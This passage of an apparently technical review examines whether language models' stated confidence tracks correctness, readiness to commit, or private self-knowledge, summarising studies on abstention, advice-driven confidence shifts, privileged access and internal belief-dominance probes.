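### The decision–truth gap

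*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* asks what stated confidence measures. In this study, which Kumaran wrote alone, a model answers a question and rates its confidence in a separate step. Later it sees the question and its answer again, without the rating, and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran then compares how well the rating predicts two things: whether the model abstains, and whether the answer is correct. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

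gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

For example, on multiple-choice trivia questions from SimpleQA, Gemma 3's ratings predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.79 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.56, a gap of +0.23. The table shows the gaps for four models that answered without reasoning first. Kumaran took science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question.

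| Model | Verbal, SimpleQA | Verbal, MMLU-Pro | Log-probability, SimpleQA | Log-probability, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.18 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The median gap was +0.13 for verbal ratings on the ten-step scale and +0.018 for log-probability confidence. Ratings from 0 to 100 had a median gap of +0.20, excluding one case where Gemma 4 rated almost every answer 100. Four reasoning models had a median gap of +0.16 across four sets of questions. When Kumaran removed a warning from the abstention prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the gaps remained.

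Ratings can predict abstention better than correctness even if they measure only the chance of being right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports 90% confidence on half of them and gets 45 right, and 60% on the other half and gets 30 right. These ratings are perfectly calibrated. If the model then abstains whenever its rating was 60%, the ratings predict abstention perfectly (AUROC 1) but correctness only moderately (AUROC 0.70). This gap of 0.30 is larger than any in the table.

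Kumaran compares two accounts of a model's certainty ratings. In the first, a rating is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model abstains when the estimate is low. In the second, the rating also includes a separate readiness to commit, unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### Taking out the evidence for the answer

To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that reflects evidence for the answer, using log-probability confidence as the measure of that evidence. A linear regression splits each rating c into a part that log-probability confidence p explains and a residual e:

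c = a + b·p + e.

If ratings are only noisy estimates of correctness, the residual should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If they also reflect a readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the residual of the ten-step ratings had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which matches the second account.

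The strength of the result varies between models. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's residual kept 90% of the original rating's power to predict abstention (measured as AUROC above 0.5), while GPT-4o's kept 17%. Most of the information about abstention in GPT-4o's ten-step ratings was therefore already in its token probabilities. When GPT-4o rated from 0 to 100 instead, the residual kept 52%.

Kumaran also ran the analysis in reverse, removing from log-probability confidence whatever it shared with the ratings. The remainder predicted correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Both residuals predict abstention about equally well, so the clearest difference between the two kinds of confidence is that only log-probability confidence predicts correctness independently of the other.

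That difference may be overstated, because the subtraction can hide information about correctness. In some cases the residual predicted correctness worse than chance. The method itself can produce this reversal, which Kumaran takes as strong evidence against the first account. When Gemma 4 rated almost every MMLU-Pro answer 100, nearly all the variation in the residual came from the log-probability term that the regression had subtracted. The residual's AUROC for correctness was about 0.2, which is 1 minus the 0.8 that log-probability confidence scored. Ratings that cluster at a few high values could produce a milder form of this effect.

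This problem can't explain why the residual predicts abstention, since the subtraction makes that link look weaker too. A different analysis, which used all the confidence measures together to predict each outcome, supports Kumaran's conclusion without relying on residuals. Verbal ratings added almost nothing of their own to the prediction of correctness, a median of 2% of the explained variation. For abstention, the stronger of the two verbal measures contributed a median of 34%.

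Another objection is harder to dismiss: the prompts for the rating and the final decision are very similar. Both show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer, while the token probabilities come from the original question. Kim and Kang found that token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text, so ratings may predict abstention well partly because the two prompts are alike. Measuring token probabilities after the same prompt as the decision would test this.

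The other objection is that correctness is not the same as certainty. If a model firmly learned the wrong director for a film, a high rating would describe its certainty accurately but weaken the measured link between ratings and correctness. The study is therefore direct evidence that ratings are a poor guide to whether an answer is true, but only indirect evidence that they are a poor guide to parametric certainty.

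### Readiness inside the model

The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations immediately after its answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. One predicted whether the model would later abstain (AUROC 0.94), and the other predicted whether its answer was correct (AUROC 0.66). The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns. Activations at the end of the question predicted abstention much less well (AUROC 0.68), so most of this signal appears once there is an answer to judge.

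We should expect some difference between the figures for abstention (0.94) and correctness (0.66) whatever the state is, because a decision depends on what happens inside the model, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may have learned wrongly. The high abstention figure is more informative. It was about 0.12 above what the ratings and token probabilities could achieve together, so the ratings reflect only part of the internal state.

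Kumaran also tested whether this state affects the decision to abstain. He compared activations for high and low ratings to get a vector, then removed the component it shared with log-probability confidence. Using the remaining vector to steer Gemma 4 towards low confidence while it was deciding made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. The corresponding vector for log-probability confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision seems to depend on both this state and log-probability confidence.

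Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence is a partial report of how ready the model is to commit to its answer. The model is asked how likely its answer is to be correct, and its reply reads like an estimate of that, but the stated confidence follows readiness to commit more closely.

### Knowledge or readiness?

This allows two readings of Jeripity Venkata's finding that, on obscure questions, lower confidence ratings were associated with following the document. Suppose a model rates its confidence at 2 out of 5 and then accepts that Nutter directed *Supercock*.

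On the first reading, the rating reflects how well the model knows the fact. The model learned the link between Trikonis and the film only weakly, which explains both the low rating and why the model gave way. Jeripity Venkata favours this reading.

On the second reading, the rating reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer. The model may remember Trikonis quite well but be unwilling to defend an answer about an obscure film, perhaps because training has made it cautious about such questions. That unwillingness would both lower the rating and lead the model to accept the document. The rating would then be faithful to the decision, because it reflects the state that produced the decision, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of what the model knows.

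To be introspectively faithful, a report must match the certainty that drove the decision, so whether the report in the second case is faithful depends on what counts as certainty. It is faithful if readiness counts, but if only parametric certainty counts, the rating predicted the choice without reporting the model's certainty.

The existing data fit either reading. The ratings predicted the model's choice but only weakly tracked whether it had known the answer, so they seem to reflect its decision more than its knowledge. The two results are on different scales, though, and only correct answers counted as resisting, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than it appears.

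Both readings can also be partly right. On Kumaran's preferred account, a rating is the sum of an estimate of correctness and a readiness to commit. The stored value modestly predicts successful corrections, which suggests that knowledge contributes something. For a knowledge conflict, the question is how much of the rating's power to predict the choice comes from the estimate and how much from the readiness to commit.

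To find out, a researcher would need cases in which the model knows an answer well but is reluctant to give it, or knows it poorly but is ready to answer. One way to create them is to train an open model on text about invented films, naming some directors in hundreds of sentences and others in only a few. Separate training could reward the model for abstaining on questions about comedies and for answering questions about dramas. Neither kind of training would include confidence ratings. The model would then rate its confidence about who directed each film before seeing a document that names someone else.

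| Invented film | Rating if it reports knowledge | Rating if it reports readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, director stated often | High | Low |
| Drama, director stated rarely | Low | High |

If the model gave higher ratings to its answers about the well-learned comedies and also defended those answers more often, its ratings would reflect knowledge that drove the choice. If it did both for the dramas instead, its ratings would be faithful to the decision but misleading about what it knows. The researcher would also have to check whether the caution training had weakened the model's memory of the comedies, for example by testing whether it still named their directors when it had to answer.

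A simpler version of this test would work on commercial models. Before showing the model any document, the researcher would ask it in separate conversations for an answer, a confidence rating, and a decision to commit or abstain. If the rating no longer predicted whether the model follows the document once the analysis accounted for that decision, the rating would more likely reflect readiness to answer than knowledge. If the rating still predicted this among answers the model was equally willing to give, and also tracked which facts the model could recall reliably, that would favour knowledge.

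## Can the input change the certainty that the model then reports?

A contradicting document, a remark about the model's earlier work, or a long stretch of irrelevant text can change how sure a model is as well as what it answers. This blurs the distinction between reporting certainty and acknowledging an outside influence, which is clearest when training has fixed the certainty before the model encounters the influence. If a source names David Nutter and the model then says it is unsure about Gus Trikonis, the source may have created the doubt.

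### The two-turn advice experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured models' confidence before and after they received advice. The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, and questions about the latitude of cities with two options each. Each test had four steps:

1. The model chooses an option, and the researchers record its calibrated log-probability confidence in that option.
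2. A second prompt repeats the question and either shows the model's first answer or replaces it with "xx".
3. The same prompt describes another language model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100%. This adviser agrees, disagrees or gives no answer.
4. The model answers again. The researchers record its confidence in the option it *first* chose, even if it has switched.

The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy. They could also measure the model's initial confidence without the model remembering the measurement, which is impossible with people.

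Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched in 85.0% of cases with its first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. With the answer visible, it never switched unless the adviser disagreed.

To judge whether these reactions were excessive, Kumaran and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the new confidence should be

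p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

Suppose the model is 80% confident and the adviser is 70% accurate. The adviser would disagree with a right answer 30% of the time and with a wrong one 70% of the time, so

p′ = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

By Bayes' rule, the model in this example should become less sure but keep its answer. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, confidence would then fall by 43 percentage points instead of 17, to about 0.37, and the model would probably switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.10 times as far as the rule prescribes.

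An average of ratios can be misleading because it gives heavy weight to cases where the correct change is tiny. But the points at which Gemma switched also suggest an overreaction. Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
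|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

When there are two options, advice that is right half the time is no better than chance and should have no effect. Gemma still usually deferred to such advice when its own confidence was below 0.77.

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect on Gemma, leaving its confidence 0.21 above the correct level even without advice. When the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled, and confidence was only 0.09 too high.

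The boost seems to depend on whose answer it is. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, Gemma switched about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2% and 31.3%). Similarly, in *Three Regimes*, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed a document less often when their earlier answer appeared as their own turn than when the user reminded them of it. However, the prompt in the advice experiment also said the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer seem less trustworthy.

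Kumaran and colleagues found a similar overreaction to opposing advice in Gemma 3 27B (3.40 times the correct change) and GPT-4o (2.44 times). But when the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o switched almost as often when it could see its own answer (83.8% of cases) as when the answer was hidden (87.9%). Its confidence was also 0.15 too low when the second prompt contained neither an answer nor advice, so the new wording alone caused some of the change. These figures come from the 2025 preprint of the study, which later appeared as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

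### Stated confidence after a contradiction

Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities, so their results concern the model's certainty, not its reports of it. Stated confidence can behave differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two open models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models' stated confidence barely changed on average, but it predicted less reliably whether they were right. When the extra passages were unhelpful or irrelevant, the models became more confident.

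These results don't necessarily conflict with the advice experiment. Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the first answer, whereas Liu and colleagues asked about whichever answer the model finally gave. A model that becomes less certain about Trikonis and switches to Nutter could report high confidence both before and after the switch. A single rating would not show the large drop in its certainty about Trikonis.

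### Praise, criticism and Shakespeare

Adding text that contains no information about the answer can also change a model's stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) added a short remark before the questions in eight classification tasks. Some remarks praised the model ("Your last answer was perfect"), some criticised it, and some were nonsense about geometry or a conversation with a toaster. The table gives averages for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

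| Added remark | Stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with log-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

The increases are small, but even criticism made the models sound more confident. The weaker correlations matter more for introspective faithfulness, because adding the same amount to every rating would have left the correlation unchanged. The remarks must have changed either which answers received higher ratings or the token probabilities. Telling the models to make their ratings reflect those probabilities had no significant effect.

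A model can rate the same reasoning differently in different contexts. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took chains of thought that Qwen3-32B had written for a set of maths problems, removed the last 64 tokens of each, and inserted a request for a confidence rating on a ten-step scale. When the prompt contained only the problem, the model rated 62.0% of its partial solutions "Almost certain", the top step. Putting 128 tokens of irrelevant text before the problem raised that share to 68.0%, and 16,000 tokens raised it to 90.4%. In their main tests, the irrelevant text came from Shakespeare's plays.

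The size of this effect depends on the rating scale. The model nearly always chose one of the top two steps, so a small rise in confidence could change many ratings. When it rated its confidence from 0 to 99 instead, the share of ratings at the maximum rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%.

The irrelevant text also changed what the model did next. In a related test, Rodionov and colleagues cut the ends off chains of thought that the model had written with extra text in its context, then let it continue for 64 tokens. The model finished reasoning in 21% of cases when it saw only the problem and in 46% when the long text came first. With the long text, it also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often, which suggests that it made fewer attempts to check its work. The higher ratings may therefore be accurate reports of a certainty that the irrelevant text had raised. But the researchers didn't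 test whether higher confidence caused the model to stop sooner.

### When the question changes the state

Asking for a rating also adds to the input. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether the request changes the state that the rating is supposed to measure. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, not certainty, in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

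For each state, the researchers built a probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, happy responses from sad ones. They then generated 100 ten-turn conversations per model. After each turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and rating before continuing the conversation. This let them read the probe at the start of the model's next message, after either the rating question or the user's real next message.

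The rating question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The ratings also followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. Where the link was positive and statistically significant, the earlier reading explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the later one 13.6%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings seem to draw on these states. However, the rating was more strongly linked to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state.

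A question about the length of the model's last response shifted the probes as much as a question about emotion did, so the emotional subject didn't cause the shift. Any request for a bare number may put the model into a different state from ordinary conversation. The probe reading taken after the question comes from the same computation that produces the rating, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. That would exaggerate how well ratings track the model's state after the question.

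Certainty may be less vulnerable than emotional state if models retrieve a value stored before the request for a rating, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* suggests Gemma 3 27B does. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models retrieved the earlier emotional state. Repeating their before-and-after comparison with a probe for confidence would show whether certainty is different.

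A request for confidence that comes before the answer can also affect that answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request from their prompts, the average log-probability confidence of base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, rose to 0.62 from 0.57 or 0.60, depending on the prompt. The models' accuracy didn't change, and instruction-tuned models showed no significant difference.

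### Certainty before and after the document

The certainty a model reports after reading a document may be accurate for that moment but differ from the certainty it had before reading. For example, two models might read a source that is right 70% of the time and names Nutter. As in the advice experiment, the only options are Trikonis and Nutter.

| | Sure of Trikonis before | Sure of Trikonis after | Reaction to the source |
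|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 37% | 2.58 times too strong |
| Second model | 57% | 37% | Correct by Bayes' rule |

Both models switch to Nutter, and both can then accurately report "I'm not sure about Trikonis." But if the first model reports "I was *never* sure about Trikonis", that report is false. Its knowledge of the director was fairly strong, and it switched because it gave the source too much weight, whereas the second model switched because its knowledge was weak. A certainty rating taken after the models see the source is the same for both, so it can't distinguish weak knowledge from excessive deference.

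It is also unclear whether the model's confidence before or after the advice "drove" its choice. Confidence before the advice plays a part, since it predicted whether Gemma would switch. Confidence after the advice is closer to the decision, but its link to the choice is less informative because, with only two options, a model whose confidence in its first answer has fallen to 37% will usually pick the other. Its later confidence would therefore predict its choice even if what it had learned in training made no difference.

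This affects how we should read Jeripity Venkata's results, because the models gave their ratings after reading the document. Low ratings that accompany a switch could reflect weak knowledge or doubt that the document created. Also, only the prior-commitment prompt showed the model an earlier answer, and in the advice experiment a visible answer raised GPT-4o's confidence by 0.14. Comparing ratings across the prompts therefore mixes what the model knew with the effect of seeing its own answer.

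### Measuring certainty before the conflict

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by measuring certainty in a separate run. They would ask who directed *Supercock*, record the model's answer and confidence, and then present the document in a new conversation that doesn't include the rating. This prevents the document from affecting the rating and the rating from affecting the choice. Jeripity Venkata did something similar with baseline correctness, but that measure treats a lucky guess and a firm memory alike. A confidence rating, or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, would distinguish them better.

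A separate run has a weakness too, because its context differs from the one in which the model makes its choice. If irrelevant text can change a rating, so can the absence of a document. Researchers could allow for this by adding a neutral document of similar length and tone that doesn't mention the director. Kumaran and colleagues used their "xx" condition for the same purpose in the advice experiment, and found how much of GPT-4o's loss of confidence was unrelated to advice.

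Asking for the rating earlier in the same conversation keeps the context more similar, but leaves the rating visible to the model. A model that can see it wrote "5 out of 5" may be less likely to change its answer, as Gemma was when it could see its own choice. Removing the rating before adding the document, as Martorell and Bianchi did between turns, would prevent this.

For open models, researchers can avoid any disturbance from asking about certainty by reading token probabilities or internal activity before the model sees the document. But token probabilities also depend on the prompt, and a probe for confidence may detect readiness to commit to an answer instead of knowledge.

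Liu and colleagues propose changing the model instead. Under one of their rules, if retrieved passages contradict each other or the facts, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without them. They used this and two related rules to select about 2,000 training examples, and report that calibration error fell by 10.9% on the type of question used in training and by 8.0% on others. But calibration can improve without the new ratings matching the model's earlier confidence. The rule would also be harmful when the document is right and the model's knowledge is out of date.

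To test whether the model can report its earlier certainty, researchers need to do more than measure it beforehand. After the model has read the document, they need to ask how sure it is of Trikonis now and how sure it would have been without the source. They could compare the second answer with the rating from the separate run. The first model in the example should answer 37% and 80%, and the second 37% and 57%. If a model answered 37% to both questions, it would be wrongly reporting the doubt that the source created as doubt it had all along.

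## Could an outside observer predict as much as the model reports?

When a model rates its certainty about *Supercock* at 2 out of 5, the rating may reflect only how hard the question looks, which any other model could estimate equally well. To show that a report draws on the model's own state, researchers need to show that an outside observer would do worse.

### Privileged access

People can tell whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others must infer it from outward signs. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) uses the hunger example to introduce a strict version for language models. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it encodes the quantity internally and can use it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably infer it.

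*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* shows how an apparent self-report can fail this test. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature, or randomness setting, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. In a second experiment, they judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

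The paper also proposes a stricter definition of introspection, under which the model must learn about its internal state more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Without that limit, an observer could use enough computation to learn almost anything about a model. For example, an observer could ask the model 20 times who directed *Supercock* and count how often it names Gus Trikonis. A single confidence rating from the model might be less accurate than that count but still meet the definition, because the count takes 20 runs.

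*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of privileged access, based on comparing each model with an observer trained on its behaviour. The researchers asked a model about its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the second character would be or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. They then gave it the real prompt in a separate conversation and checked whether its prediction was correct. The model had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

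Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common response. After training on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained other models to predict each model's behaviour from the same number of examples. Every model predicted itself better than these observers did, which suggests that the examples were not its only source of information. Llama 70B, for instance, predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted to match, although its prediction training included no examples of the new behaviour.

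A model could have this advantage without inspecting its own state. Binder and colleagues suggest that it may work out internally what it would answer and then report a property of that answer. The observer can't do this as well because it runs a different network. The advantage disappeared on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that strong results required special training. That study also controls for how similar two models are, since a model may predict a similar model almost as well as it predicts itself.

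### Do models know their own strengths?

Confidence is a harder case than behaviour, because models tend to find the same questions difficult. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to that model. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code. The models answered yes or no, and separately attempted the questions.

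The first analysis looked for a shared sense of difficulty, in four steps:

1. Assume that each yes or no comes from a hidden, graded level of confidence. The model says yes when this level passes its own threshold, which is lower for a bold model than for a cautious one.
2. For each pair of models, count the questions on which both say yes, both say no, or only one says yes.
3. Use these counts to estimate how closely the two hidden levels are related. This estimate is called a tetrachoric correlation.
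4. Look for a single scale that explains most of the correlations among all 20 models. This is factor analysis.

Suppose two models are asked whether they can answer each of 100 questions. The first answers yes for 80 and the second for 40, all of them among the first model's 80. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. But on all 40 questions where they differ, the first model answers yes and the second answers no, as would happen if both ranked the questions in the same order and the second had a higher threshold for answering yes. The tetrachoric correlation is therefore 1.

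On general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD dataset, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. Models mostly agreed about which questions were hard but differed in how readily they said yes. Moran and Whiting found no single scale for the mathematics and coding benchmarks, but they treat those results as exploratory because the data violated the method's assumptions.

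A shared sense of difficulty could still be accurate. On SQuAD, the scale for confidence correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale for actual performance. Most of this correlation came from questions that nearly every model could answer or almost none could. On the rest, the correlation fell to 0.23.

### When two models disagree

The second analysis, called pairwise calibration, asks whether the more confident of two models is more likely to be right. Take two models and four films:

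| Film | A says it knows the director | A is right | B says it knows the director | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obscure | No | No | No | No |
| Less famous, first | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Less famous, second | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Judged separately, both models seem to have some self-knowledge, since each model's confidence predicts its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.75. Comparing them means scoring a yes or a right answer as 1 and a no or a wrong answer as 0, then subtracting B's scores from A's. The differences in confidence are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the differences in correctness are 0, 0, 1 and −1. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether the two sets of differences rise and fall together. Here it is 0, because only A was confident on the last two films, but A alone was right on one and B alone was right on the other. If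 A had said no to the last film and B had said yes, tau would be 1.

The study's average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems. Even these small values may not reflect information about particular questions. If one model is both more capable and more confident than another, its extra confidence will often be justified even if that confidence doesn't track which questions it does better on. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems.

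The exception arose because models trained to reason at length often solved the problem when asked whether they could solve it, and then reported the outcome. The relationship was strongest when one model had this training and the other did not (median tau 0.129). It was not statistically significant between two models of the same kind.

Moran and Whiting exclude this from self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. That may be too strict for factual questions, where trying to recall a name is a sensible way to find out whether one knows it. But when the model writes its attempt down, an observer can read it too, so the model has no privileged access. An attempt that stays inside the network, like the one that may explain Binder and colleagues' results, could give the model such access.

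They also compared a model's own confidence with the consensus of all the models. For each benchmark they picked a typical model, asked it about its confidence 20 times, and used the share of yes answers to predict whether it was right. A simple classifier, trained to recognise right and wrong answers, also predicted this from the question and surface features of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as how often it wrote "maybe" or "stuck". The table gives the AUROC for each.

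| Benchmark | Model | Own confidence | Consensus | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law (LegalBench) | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics (OmniMath) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
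| Scientific code (SciCode) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The consensus matched or beat the model's own confidence every time. But this comparison favours the consensus, because averaging 20 models cancels out many of their errors. The consensus could do better even if each model had information about itself that the others lacked. The classifier's results count against Jeripity Venkata's advice to read the confidence and ignore the argument, since the text around the judgement predicted correctness better than the judgement did in four of the seven cases.

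The pairwise test is fairer but also has weaknesses. A yes-or-no answer hides differences in degree, so two models may both say yes when one is far surer. Some differences in performance may also be close to chance. If two models each have a faint memory of Trikonis, a small change in wording could decide which one names him, and even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't predict the result. The study therefore shows that models' yes-or-no judgements reveal almost nothing about their relative strengths, but it doesn't rule out that a finer measure could reveal some private information.

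### What this means for the correlation of 0.134

Under knowledge conflict, models' confidence ratings on obscure questions correlated at 0.134 with whether they had known the answer. Jeripity Venkata cites Moran and Whiting and argues that this shows "modest individuated signal beyond entity fame". The result does go beyond fame, since page views didn't predict confidence on those questions. But fame is only one visible sign of difficulty, and any model can use others. A question about someone's occupation may be easier to guess than one about a screenwriter, and a person's name may hint at their country.

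A weak link between a question's visible difficulty and both the rating and correctness would be enough to explain a correlation of this size. If difficulty correlated at 0.37 with each, and nothing else linked the rating to correctness, those two would correlate at 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14. Differences between models could also contribute. If the models that knew more answers also tended to give higher ratings, pooling their responses would produce a positive correlation even if no model could tell which answers it knew.

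Another model's confidence would probably predict baseline correctness equally well, though nobody appears to have checked. If a model knew half the answers, a correlation of 0.134 would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.58. The consensus did much better than that on SQuAD, although those questions probably varied more in difficulty than the 100 most obscure ones in PopQA.

One model's uncertainty can also indicate how hard a question is for others. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) reworded mathematics problems in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. On two problem sets, this inconsistency had rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 with the share of other models that failed the original problem. The correlations remained among problems the model itself had solved (0.42 and 0.55). The study measured inconsistency in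 answers rather than stated ratings, but it shows that a model can share much of its uncertainty with others.

Jeripity Venkata's data would allow a direct test, because all eight models rated the same questions. Let k be 1 if a model knew the answer and 0 if it did not, c its own rating, and m the average rating from the other models. The regression

logit P(k = 1) = β₀ + β₁c + β₂m

would show whether the model's own rating adds anything to the others' ratings. If β₁ is close to zero, the rating carries no detectable private information. The ratings should come from prompts without a document or an earlier answer, and before any written reasoning. Otherwise a model could recall "Gus Trikonis" in its chain of thought and base its rating on having done so, much as the reasoning models did in mathematics.

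A model could fail this test and still be introspectively faithful, since the term requires only that its reports match its certainty. Models learn from similar text, so they are probably certain about similar questions, and an accurate report about one model's certainty would also describe the others'. The cases that matter are those where one model differs from the rest. If most models can't name the director of *Supercock* but one correctly answers Trikonis with high certainty, a rating based on how the question looks will be wrong for that model.

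### Measuring which answer dominates inside a model

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) measured models' internal states during an actual knowledge conflict and asked the models to predict those states. The study took factual questions that the models answered correctly unaided, added a false claim such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York", and let the models reason before answering. The main tests used Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

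Their measure, belief dominance, is the share of a model's internal states from which a particular answer can be read. For each token of the reasoning and each layer of the network, they copied the model's activations into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the x. The model then continued the text. If the activations represented Paris, it would tend to write about Paris. They repeated this at several layers of the second prompt and scored 1 if the answer appeared in any of the resulting texts, and 0 otherwise. Belief dominance is the average score:

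BD(b) = (1 / nL) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b),

where b is the answer, n the number of tokens, L the number of layers, hᵢₗ the activations at token i and layer l, and ψ the score of 0 or 1.

In the film example, suppose the reasoning has 10 tokens and the network has 10 layers, giving 100 internal states. If Trikonis appears in the texts from 40 of them and David Nutter in the texts from 25, their scores are 0.40 and 0.25. The difference of 0.15 favours the model's own answer.

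With no false claim, the median difference was 0.61 for Llama and 0.45 for Gemma. A flat false assertion reduced it to 0.21 for Llama and −0.35 for Gemma, so the claim dominated in Gemma but not in Llama. Attributing the claim to an encyclopedia instead of an anonymous Reddit post moved both models further towards the claim.

The difference also predicted the final answer in 90% of cases. Counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning predicted it in 73%. To test for a causal role, the researchers added activations representing the answer the model had not chosen. This flipped the final answer in 28% of cases on average. In a test on Llama, unrelated activations flipped it in 6.5% of cases. Some answers flipped even when the written reasoning stayed the same. Belief dominance is therefore closer to the state that "drove" a choice than page views or baseline correctness can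 be.

However, it reflects how strongly a name is present while the model reasons after reading the claim, not the model's parametric certainty. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say it doesn't measure whether the model takes the answer to be true.

To see whether models could report this state, the researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high. They showed each model 30 prompts with these labels, described only as the activation of its "brain", and asked it to label new prompts. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Llama was right 46% of the time for the dominance of the true answer and 54% for the dominance of the false one. Gemma was right 48% and 42% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-4B did about as well, at 44% and 48%.

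### Predicting the same labels from names alone

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed that a simple classifier can match these results without access to the conflict. Its only input was a pair of names, such as France and New York, or Paris and New York. Each name was represented by its input-layer embedding, which the model looks up before it processes any context. The input didn't include the question, the source of the claim, or the fact that the claim was false.

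The table gives the accuracy of each method. The test set had equal numbers of low, middle and high labels, so guessing the most common label gave no advantage.

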